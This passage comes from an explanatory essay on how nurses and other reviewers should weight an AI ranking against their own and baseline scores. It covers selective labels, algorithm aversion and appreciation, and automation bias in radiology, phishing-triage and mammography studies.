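The weights of 0.39, 0.57 and 0.04 may not suit any patient. Suppose the AI's error standard deviation is 7 for 90% of patients and 14 for the other 10%, whose notes are misleading. The AI's errors are closely correlated with the baseline's in the first group, but in the second they come from the notes, which the baseline doesn't use. The nurse and the baseline are as accurate as before in both groups.

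| | Ordinary notes (90%) | Misleading notes (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error standard deviation | 7 | 14 |
| Correlation of AI and baseline errors | 0.76 | 0 |
| Nurse's best weight | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| AI's best weight | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Baseline's best weight | 0 | 0.31 |

(These are the best weights if none may be negative, and rounding leaves the last column just short of 1.)

Pooling the two groups reproduces the AI's error standard deviation of 8 and the correlation of 0.6, so a ward that looked only at its overall figures would see nothing unusual. If it used the overall weights for everyone, it would lose almost no accuracy in the first group. In the second, the final scores would have an error standard deviation of 8.9 instead of 6.7. The baseline would get a weight of 0.04 in that group, although it should get more weight than the AI.

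The ward can act on this only if it can tell the groups apart before the outcome is known. It might separate patients by age, the reason they came in, or whether the notes were written through an interpreter. Hospital is another possible division. In Edelson and colleagues' study, the Rothman Index was slightly ahead of NEWS2 at one hospital (0.881 against 0.874) and clearly behind at another (0.746 against 0.780).

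### What the reviewer adds

The nurse is less accurate than the AI but still deserves a weight of 0.39, because the nurse makes different errors. That is plausible if the nurse has been to the bedside and noticed that the patient is gray and sweating, since neither column reflects those signs.

When such information makes the nurse more accurate, and not just more confident, the AI should count for less, even if its own accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose that for patients with clear bedside signs the nurse's error standard deviation falls from 10 to 5, and nothing else changes. The best weights become 0.72 for the nurse, 0.26 for the AI and 0.02 for the baseline. A nurse who moves halfway toward the AI for every patient would then give it slightly too little weight for most patients and about twice the right weight for those with clear signs.

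If the nurse only reads the notes that the AI model reads, the nurse's ranking deserves less weight. Without the baseline, the nurse's ranking deserves a weight of 0.39 and the AI's 0.61 when their errors are unrelated. The nurse's weight falls to 0.24 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, and to zero at 0.8. An organization that wants a human check on the AI therefore has good reason to give the reviewer time to examine the case itself.

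A reviewer can also add something by using the same information better. Srirag and colleagues gave three emergency clinicians and the six models the same 50 simulated conversations, and let them choose when to assign an urgency level. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 is chance agreement, the clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, and the best model scored 0.30. Removing the opening exchange about the patient's main complaint changed the models' answers, but removing later exchanges hardly changed them. On a larger set of completed records, the same models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. An AI score produced early in a patient's visit may therefore deserve much less weight than the published accuracy on full records suggests.

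### How exact the weights need to be

No nurse knows these variances exactly. To work out how much that matters when a judge has one advisor, Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compared weighting the two estimates by how accurate each seems, averaging them, and choosing whichever seems better. Their analysis is mathematical, with no participants, and assumes unbiased estimates with independent errors.

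It uses two quantities. The first, m, is the advisor's error variance divided by the judge's. With the AI as advisor and the nurse as judge, m is 64 / 100 = 0.64. The second, p, is the factor by which the judge misperceives that ratio. A nurse with p = 3 acts as if the ratio were 1.92, and so believes the AI is less accurate than the nurse. The final variance, as a share of the judge's original error variance, is m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)² for weighting and (1 + m) / 4 for averaging. For choosing, it is m if the judge picks the advisor and 1 if not. The table applies these formulas to a nurse whose error variance is 100.

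| Final error variance | AI's error SD is 8, nurse knows it (p = 1) | AI's error SD is 8, nurse overrates self (p = 3) | AI's error SD is 5, nurse overrates self (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by apparent accuracy | **39** | 51 | 27 |
| Plain average | 41 | **41** | 31 |
| Choose the better-looking source | 64 | 100 | **25** |

When the nurse and the AI are close in accuracy, even perfect weighting is hardly better than averaging, and an overconfident nurse does better with the average. As the gap in accuracy grows, weighting beats averaging even when the nurse misjudges the gap by more. Choosing one source's score works best only when that source is much better and the nurse recognizes this but badly underestimates the difference. Choosing carries a serious risk, shown in the middle column, where the nurse picks the wrong source and gains nothing from the AI. The nurse described earlier,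 who always either keeps their own score or adopts the AI's, takes this risk with every patient.

Bednarik and Schultze also tested a mixed strategy, in which the judge averages the two sources unless one seems more than three times as accurate as the other, measured by error variance, and then uses only that one. Plain weighting did better in a wide range of situations. They argue that weighting does well because a judge with one advisor has only one ratio to estimate. With three sources whose errors may be correlated, the judge has to estimate five quantities (two ratios of variances and three correlations), which leaves more room for mistakes.

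Forecasters have long dealt with that problem. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory, a result known as the "forecast combination puzzle". One reason is that the weights contain estimation error. In the ward's example with shared inputs, the error standard deviation would be 6.9 with equal weights, 6.5 with weights that ignore the correlation and 6.2 with the best weights, all well below the AI's 8. For a ward, avoiding a weight near 0 or 1 on the wrong source seems more important than getting the second decimal place right.

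### Estimating the errors from past cases

The ward needs a set of past patients, each with the nurse's first score, the AI score, the baseline score and a reference score for how urgent the patient really was. Senior clinicians could set the reference score by reading the full record afterwards, without seeing either ranking. The nurse's score has to be the first one, because the final score may already contain the AI's errors.

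Each source's error is its score minus the reference. If the AI's scores are 5 points too high on average, the analyst should first subtract 5 from all of them, since the benchmark assumes unbiased sources. The analyst then puts the variances and covariances of the remaining errors into the equations above. Wang and colleagues explain that regressing the reference on the three scores, with no constant and with weights that must sum to 1, gives the same answer in one step.

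A common shortcut is to ignore the covariances and weight each ranking in proportion to 1 / error variance. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that this discards information about shared errors, but that these are hard to estimate from a small sample. With 30 patients, a measured correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8. Even if the ward knew the variances exactly, the baseline's best weight could be anywhere from 0.15 to −0.13. With 300 patients, that range narrows to between 0.08 and about zero. In the forecasting studies that Wang and colleagues review, combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them.

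The shortcut has another problem on a ward, where the senior clinicians' reference scores are themselves uncertain. If the errors in those scores have a standard deviation of 20, they add 400 to all three variances, and the shortcut gives nearly equal weights of 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31. If the reference errors are unrelated to the other errors, they also add 400 to every covariance. The additions then cancel out in the full method, so they don't bias its weights on average. A ward with a noisy reference and few cases may do best to start from equal weights and move partway toward the full method's estimate.

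The analyst should repeat all this for each type of case with enough patients, and again whenever the AI model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that a provider may not be serving the model its documents describe, so the ward should also regularly rescore a fixed set of old cases to detect unannounced changes.

### When outcomes are known only for reviewed cases

Even a large set of past cases can be misleading. Suppose an AI ranks 1,000 patients low, and 20 of them are urgent. Nurses pick out 50 who look ill, and examinations show that 15 of these are urgent. Of the low-ranked patients with recorded examinations, 30% were urgent, but the rate among all 1,000 is 2%. The records also omit the five urgent patients whom both the AI and the nurses missed. If staff had instead examined only the patients at the top of the AI's list, the records would include the AI's false alarms but none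 of its misses.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation, all of which involve deciding which cases to look at.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models on heart tracings from emergency patients who had gone on to an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models ranked those who needed a procedure to restore blood flow above those who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked those who had a major cardiac event within 30 days above those who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. The two outcomes differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.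 The researchers' explanation, which fits the example above, is that doctors test patients with normal-looking tracings only when something else worries them, such as their symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore look like a sign of danger.

Adjusting for the model's inputs doesn't solve this. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, reweighting the tested patients by those inputs left the ranking reversed. Reweighting by the true probability of being tested, which also depended on information the model didn't have, corrected it.

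A hospital doesn't normally know those probabilities, but it can set them by examining a random sample of the patients nobody selected. If it examines one in five, each counts five times in the estimates. Only five of the 950 unexamined patients in the example are urgent, so a one-in-five sample would find one on average, and the hospital would have to pool many samples. It can learn more from the same number of examinations by sampling discordant cases at a higher rate, as long as it records the rate. Outcomes recorded for every patient, such as death or an unplanned return within 30 days, can also help, though they are rough measures of urgency.

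Without such a sample, the hospital has to make assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker may have seen information that the algorithm lacks. An exact answer requires assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded data, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. The first assumption fails whenever nurses select patients by how ill they look.

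Another approach uses expert judgment to fill in some of the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed doing this for cases where experts consistently make the same decision. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it is circular for setting weights. If the hospital counts a patient as not urgent because nurses always pass over such patients, it can never discover that the nurses are wrong.

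Even a complete set of outcomes can mislead, because acting on a case may change its outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls this problem *intervention effects*. If the nurse goes to bed 11 early because the AI ranked it second, and treatment prevents a collapse, the record will show a patient who stayed well and the AI's high score will look like an error. The reference score should therefore describe how urgent the patient's condition was when the nurse had to decide, not just how things turned out.

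## Predicting when reviewers will discount the AI ranking

In the ward's example with unrelated errors and no baseline, the AI score should have received a weight of 0.61 and the nurse's first score 0.39. Laboratory results suggest that many people would reverse these weights. A meta-analysis of 129 judge-advisor datasets, with 17,296 participants, found that people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice on average.

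Again, most of the evidence on discounting applies to the ward only by analogy. In the closest study, radiologists read real X-rays alongside an AI model's scores.

### How far people move toward advice

People give more weight to advice when the advisor is described as high quality. In the meta-analysis, they moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested a low-quality advisor, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one. A low-quality advisor might be a "novice", and a high-quality one an expert or the average of many people's answers. The researchers concluded that people treat low-quality and neutral advisors alike, although one of their models did detect a difference. They could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of their results, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether people recognize good advice without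 a label.

Whether 37% is too little weight depends on the advisor's accuracy. If the judge's and advisor's errors are unrelated, 37% is the best weight when the advisor's error variance is 1.7 times the judge's. But in many of these experiments the advisor is another participant, so the two are equally accurate on average and the best weight is 50%. An AI that is more accurate than its reviewer should get more than 50%, so even 48% would be too little.

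The true averages may be lower than these, because studies with low weights appear to have gone unpublished and because truncating negative weights to 0 raises the average.

The type of question also matters. With a neutral advisor, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as stock forecasts. In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting game, each of the three advisors had a pooled weight of at least 0.55 when it appeared alone. A patient's urgency is often uncertain, so nurses may take more advice than students estimating distances. Age, gender and how individualistic people's country was made no detectable difference, although few participants were children or over 65.

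### Why people favor their own estimate

One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. The nurse knows that bed 7 got a high score because the patient looked gray and breathless, but the AI column shows only a "3". This fits the finding that people take more advice when they know little about a question or find it difficult. Another explanation is that people overrate their own accuracy. Showing the AI's reasons should help in the first case, and showing nurses their own track record should help in the second.

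In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI recommendation next to their own allocation, which they could revise. Half got an aggressive recommendation and half a conservative one, assigned at random.

Choi and colleagues scored each portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. The two groups, each given a different recommendation, would have ended up 1 apart on average if everyone had copied the AI and about 0 apart if everyone had ignored it. The actual difference was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). Because the recommendations were assigned at random, people changing their minds on a second look can't explain this difference. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios,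 and nearly all of these moved toward the AI's, going about halfway.

Half of each group also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. The difference was 0.41 with the explanation and 0.32 without it, a gap that could easily be chance. But an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect, since its results are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.2. So it is only weak evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it.

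Choi and colleagues' study gives clearer evidence that people overrate themselves. After making their decisions, 27% of participants said their original portfolio had offered a higher expected return than the AI's at lower risk. The researchers calculated that this was true of 3%. Participants who were wrong about this revised their portfolios as much as others did, but less in the AI's direction. Because they were asked about this belief after deciding, it may have been a justification for ignoring the AI rather than the cause.

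There is no single correct choice of pension portfolio, so 0.37 isn't necessarily too low. The experiment also had no human advisor, so it can't show whether people would have treated a person's advice differently.

### When the advisor is an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people weight identical advice differently when its label changes. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed everyone the figure 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and the others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. When the human advisor was a single other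 participant, it was 0.50 for the algorithm and 0.35 for the human.

This surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues described one of their experiments to other researchers, who predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight.

Even so, people who got almost perfect advice from an algorithm moved no more than halfway toward it. Another experiment, with 403 people, suggests that this is partly because people trust their own estimates more than other people's. Participants estimated how a US state ranked by number of airline passengers, and chose beforehand whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. They were also more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's, even though the other participant would get the same information.

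If nurses on a ward move their own scores only 40% of the way toward the AI score, that doesn't necessarily mean they distrust AI, because they might move even less toward a colleague's score.

### After a visible mistake

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied the effect of seeing them. In the first of its five studies, participants played an admissions officer and used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the main task, some saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

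Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total, and the model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by arguing that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after the same mistake.

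These results conflict less with Logg and colleagues' than the two titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Participants also had to use the model for all ten students or none, whereas someone in a judge-advisor experiment who loses some confidence in an advisor can still move their estimate partway toward the advice.

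That difference may help explain a more recent failure to find algorithm aversion. The conference abstract *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, describes two preregistered studies that tried to produce it. Participants saw feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect, yet they discounted its advice less than identical advice labeled as human. They discounted advice presented as combining an algorithm's judgment with a person's about as much as the algorithm's. Because these studies compare labels, they don't rule out that seeing mistakes lowers the weight people give to both human and algorithmic advice.

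On a ward, false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A nurse who hurries to a patient the AI ranked highly and finds them sitting up and reading sees the mistake at once, but an urgent patient ranked near the bottom may not be discovered until someone else's shift. One memorable false alarm could lead the nurse to give the AI less weight, even if its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### Expertise

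In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in US national security with 301 members of the public. Everyone guessed a man's weight and made three forecasts, including the probability that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The professionals gave both very little weight, less than the 0.30 typical for human advice. A later reanalysis that estimated the weights by regression found the same pattern.

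The professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. This result is less certain, because it is based on three events and the advice wasn't always good. The advice put the chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 at only 12%, and one did so on December 29. Anyone who ignored that advice may well have done better. The two groups also differed in gender as well as expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and about half of the public sample were women.

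The professionals were no more accurate than the public, even when the advice came from people, so greater accuracy does not justify the lower weight they gave advice.

### Radiologists with an AI's scores

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of real past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI model's scores, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI model used only the image and gave a probability for each of several conditions. Before starting, the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output and read how accurate it had been in earlier research.

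The radiologists used a slider to report the probability that each patient had each condition, then recommended treatment or follow-up where they thought it necessary. The main results cover two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lungs and an abnormality of the heart or central chest. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists as the reference.

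The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier scores. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI's scores.

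The AI model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It ranked a patient with a condition above one without it 85% of the time, and an ideal combination of its scores with the radiologists' own judgments would have done so 88% of the time. Seeing the scores brought the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's on average but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

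The flat average hid both gains and losses. The AI's scores helped when they were close to zero and when the radiologist was unsure without them. They did harm when they were in the middle of the range and when the radiologist was already confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

This AI model was first described in 2019, and current systems are much more capable. A better model would offer larger gains to a radiologist who used it well, but the radiologists gained nothing on average from a model that already outperformed most of them.

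### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain this result, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined their own evidence with the AI's. Their equation uses log-odds. The odds of a condition are its probability divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. The equation is

log-odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds without the AI

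The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the AI's score is in a patient with the condition than in one without it. Separate pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so a reader who uses all the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. The two numbers needn't sum to 1, because they aren't shares like the weight of advice. If b is smaller than d, the reader shows automation neglect.

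The radiologists gave the AI's evidence an estimated weight (b) of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight (d) of 0.88. These estimates come from the version of the model that fitted best by a wide margin, which assumes that radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. In a version where they correctly allow for the overlap across all the conditions, b rises to 0.53. How much they neglected the AI's evidence therefore depends on the model, but b was well below d in every version.

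Automation neglect alone can't explain why the AI's scores sometimes made the radiologists worse. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist thinks one patient has a 50% chance of having it, and the AI gives 30%. Is the AI's score evidence for the condition or against it?

Taken by itself, the AI's score of 30% is evidence that the patient has the condition, because it is three times the usual rate of 10%. The odds are 3/7 for this patient and 1/9 for the average patient, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. But the AI model drew on the same cloudy patch that made the radiologist suspicious. When a patch looks that suspicious to a radiologist, the AI usually gives more than 30%, so this score is mildly reassuring. If 40% of patients with this pair of scores have the condition, the radiologist should lower their estimate from 50% to 40%.

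A radiologist who understands the overlap but gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight would go down to 45%, which is in the right direction but not far enough. If this shift changes the decision about follow-up, the new decision is always the one the full evidence supports. So a reader whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight benefits less than they could, but is never worse off than without the AI.

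A radiologist who overlooks the overlap, an error called signal dependence neglect, revises the probability in the wrong direction. It would rise to 79% with full weight on both sources and to 59% with the estimated values of b and d. If the radiologist recommends follow-up above 55%, seeing the AI's score leads them to recommend an unjustified follow-up that they would otherwise have rightly declined.

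In this example, neglecting the AI makes the radiologist's error smaller, since 59% is closer to the right answer than 79%. Persuading the radiologist to trust the AI more, without explaining the overlap, would make the error larger.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether real readings followed this pattern. They compared how much the AI's score actually added with how much it seemed to add if a reader ignored the overlap. The last column shows how seeing the AI's scores changed the gap between the radiologist's probability and the reference (0 or 1).

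| What the AI's score seemed to add | Share of readings | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by the shares, these changes total +0.002, which is tiny next to an average error of 0.22. The gains in a quarter of the readings and the losses in the rest nearly cancel.

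The researchers hadn't preregistered this model, and the estimates describe a typical radiologist. Individuals varied, and 48% were more accurate with the AI's scores than without them. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. According to later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a case is usually better left to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

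The radiologists gave a probability for one patient at a time and had no baseline, so the values 0.26 and 0.88 shouldn't be applied to a ward. The error could still arise in the same way there, because a nurse who has read the admission notes and then sees an AI ranking drawn from them also has two overlapping sources of information.

### The same weight for every case

People seem to change how much weight they give the AI only slightly when they have private information, such as clear signs at the bedside. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm. They tended to average the algorithm's prediction with their own, using roughly the same weight whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when their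 private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The radiology experiment had a similar result. Having the clinical history, which the AI model lacked, did not significantly change how far the radiologists moved toward the AI's scores.

How much accuracy is lost by using a constant weight depends on how good the private information is. The table below shows this for a nurse who always gives the AI a weight of 0.37, the meta-analysis's figure for a neutral advisor. As before, the AI's error standard deviation is 8 and the errors are unrelated.

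| What the nurse knows | Nurse's error SD | AI's best weight | Final error SD with the best weight | Final error SD with a weight of 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 10 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Clear bedside signs | 5 | 0.28 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Unmistakable signs | 2 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

In the first row, the nurse discounts the AI, and in the last row, the nurse would do better to ignore it. Ward managers who looked only at the average weight might decide that their nurses give the AI too little weight and urge them to give it more. That would help with ordinary patients but make things worse for those whose condition is obvious at the bedside.

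Two changes helped participants in the demand experiments. Showing people which inputs the algorithm used, even though its workings stayed hidden, reduced prediction error by 25%. In another experiment, encouraging people to stop averaging and adjust the algorithm's prediction only for their private information reduced error by 34%. With the second approach, a nurse on a ward would start from the AI score and add points for a patient who looks gray and sweaty. But the nurse would no longer form a separate score, so any error in the AI score would stay in the final score unless the private information happened to reveal it.

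### A checklist for predicting discounting

Reviewers are likely to give the AI ranking less weight under the conditions below, though not always less than is warranted. A ward can test each prediction by comparing how much weight reviewers give the AI ranking in cases with and without the condition.

| Condition | Comparison to make on the ward | Support for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse has already recorded a first judgment | Shifts with and without a required first score, using the group comparison that needs no first judgment | Plausible but indirect, because most experiments always collect a first estimate and so can't isolate its effect |
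| The nurse is an expert | Senior and junior nurses scoring the same patients | Moderate: Logg and colleagues found it in one group of professionals, and Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists underweighted the AI but had no lay comparison group |
| The nurse has seen the AI make a mistake | The weeks before and after a well-known mistake | Mixed: Dietvorst and colleagues found a strong reaction in an all-or-nothing choice, while Darrah and colleagues found no aversion when people could move part of the way |
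| The nurse has strong private information | Patients the nurse has examined and patients known only from the notes | The weight should fall, but probably by too little, so true discounting is more likely when the nurse knows nothing special |

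## Predicting when reviewers will follow the AI ranking into error

A nurse who gives the AI too little weight on average can still copy some of its worst mistakes. The AI's false alarms are easier to notice than its misses, because a nurse who follows a low ranking stays away from the patient. This suggests that reviewers defer most on the cases the AI marks as unimportant, which a ward could test.

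The most direct evidence is a randomized trial in which security analysts worked through a queue ranked by an AI system, but even that trial had no baseline column. The other studies concern medical scans, diagnoses, school grades and calls about children at risk, so they apply to the ward only by analogy.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

A phishing email tries to trick its recipient into doing something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake website. Employees report suspicious emails to their company's security team, where analysts pick out the few dangerous ones. Microsoft sells an AI agent that classifies each reported email as malicious or not and adds a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft.

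Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned 52 analysts to a control arm, which saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another 56, the "Aware" arm, first saw the five emails that the AI agent had called malicious and then the 20 it had called not malicious, each with the agent's verdict and explanation. They also read that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. The remaining 59, the "Blind" arm, saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts, and did not know that AI had set the order.

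The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by giving one phishing email in each queue a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email a false "malicious" verdict. The explanations for these verdicts did not obviously conflict with the emails. Analysts in the control arm judged the same emails without the verdicts, which shows how often analysts misjudge them without help.

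| Agent's verdict | Control arm's answer matched it | Aware arm's answer matched it | Share of would-be dissenters who matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", correct | 65% | 86% | 60% |
| "Not malicious", false | 17% | 46% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% | 33% |
| "Malicious", false | 48% | 54% | 12% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those phishing emails, while analysts in the control arm missed 17% (second row). A false "malicious" verdict made much less difference.

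The last column, which is not in Bono's paper, shows the share of analysts swayed by each verdict, out of those who would have disagreed with it on their own. For the phishing email in the second row, 83% of analysts would have caught it on their own, and the verdict turned 29 of those 83 into misses, or 35%. This assumes that no verdict pushed analysts toward the opposite answer. "Not malicious" verdicts swayed a larger share than "malicious" ones, whether they were right or wrong. They also swayed a larger share when they were right, so the analysts were still using some judgment.

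Each analyst saw only one seeded error of each kind, so the results are imprecise. Treating the four percentages for false verdicts as simple counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 points for the effect of a false "not malicious" verdict, and −13 to 25 points for a false "malicious" one. The gap between the two effects is 23 points, with an interval from −2 to 48. The trial therefore shows that analysts followed false "not malicious" verdicts, but only suggests that they followed these more than false "malicious" ones.

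Queue order may also have contributed. In the Aware arm, the missed phishing email came among 19 harmless ones, after the analyst had finished the emails that looked dangerous. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer aids reduced this effect, while inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers. The Blind arm had the same order without the verdicts. Its miss rate on these emails would show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report it.

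### Should anyone read the emails marked harmless?

In normal use, Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono estimated that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control arm, but nobody in the trial worked this way. The Aware arm judged all 25 emails, and Bono calculated what would have happened if they had seen only the first five. About 83% of the estimated gain came from not reviewing the other 20 emails, and 17% came from the verdicts and explanations. The Aware arm took 11% less time than the control arm to review the whole queue, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

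The gain of 6.5 times also depends on the assumptions that the agent makes no mistakes and that 12% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious, the agent catches 80% of them, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close emails it judges "not malicious" without human review, because analysts who see that verdict mostly agree with it. But the same numbers also support giving those emails to reviewers who have not seen the verdict. Human review worked well in the control arm, where analysts did not see the verdict and caught 83% of the phishing emails that the agent was set to pass.

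The choice depends on how much damage a missed phishing email would do. The table below applies the trial's percentages to 20 emails that the agent labels not malicious, of which 19 are harmless and one is phishing.

| What happens to the 20 emails | Expected false alarms | Expected phishing emails missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them unread | 0 | 1 |
| An analyst who sees the verdicts reads them | 2.7 | 0.46 |
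| An analyst who has not seen the verdicts reads them | 6.7 | 0.17 |

If a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, closing the emails unread is best. If it is more than about 14 times as bad, having an analyst read them without the verdicts is best. In between, showing the analyst the verdicts is best. These comparisons leave out the analysts' time, and counting it would favor closing the emails.

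The trial based part of analysts' pay on a score that gave four points for each phishing email caught and one for each harmless email passed. Copying the agent on all 20 emails would have earned 19 points, and the Aware arm averaged 18.5. By that standard, the analysts did not show automation bias, since trusting the agent more would have raised their scores slightly. A company that could lose its customer database to a single phishing email would give far more than four points for catching one, and the same behavior would count as serious over-reliance. Pay also depended on speed, which may have encouraged analysts to accept the agent's verdicts.

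Bono works for Microsoft, and the paper's conclusion supports the way Microsoft's product already operates, so the claim that the productivity gain does not reduce protection deserves a close look. With the less accurate agent, the analysts would have caught 70% of all phishing emails, compared with 79% in the control arm. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for the analysts' experience and was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can't rule out a larger loss.

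The calculation above also depends on the share of "not malicious" verdicts that are wrong, which the trial set at 1 in 20. If it were 1 in 200, both thresholds would be about ten times higher, and closing the emails would look much better. But a company that never reads the closed emails has a severe selective labels problem, because it can't find out whether the share is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20, or whether an attacker has found wording that the agent always passes.

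### Mammograms the AI failed to mark

Breast radiologists also seem to miss more when the AI does. In *Automation bias in action* (full study published in *Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from Britain's National Health Service to read 60 mammograms twice with eye tracking. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first worked without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each one from 0 to 100.

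The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. The readers' eyes also paused less often on these cases with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The researchers attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort" in a passage of the *Radiology* paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The pause rate fell by only about 6%, however. This is a sign that the readers searched differently, but it does not fully explain why they missed so many more cancers.

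Another 14 cases were healthy women in whom the AI had wrongly marked something. The share of these women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although following the AI's marks would have meant recalling more of them for further tests. One mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may help explain this. The AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman without AI, but only two would have with it. A score of 35 out of 100 may reassure a reader who is already worried, in which case the marks worked more like a low ranking than an alarm.

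The order of the readings could also explain both results. Every reader worked without AI first, so if they became less inclined to recall women in the second round for any reason, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown whether this happened. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this explanation, because readers' gaze changed only on the cases that the AI got wrong.

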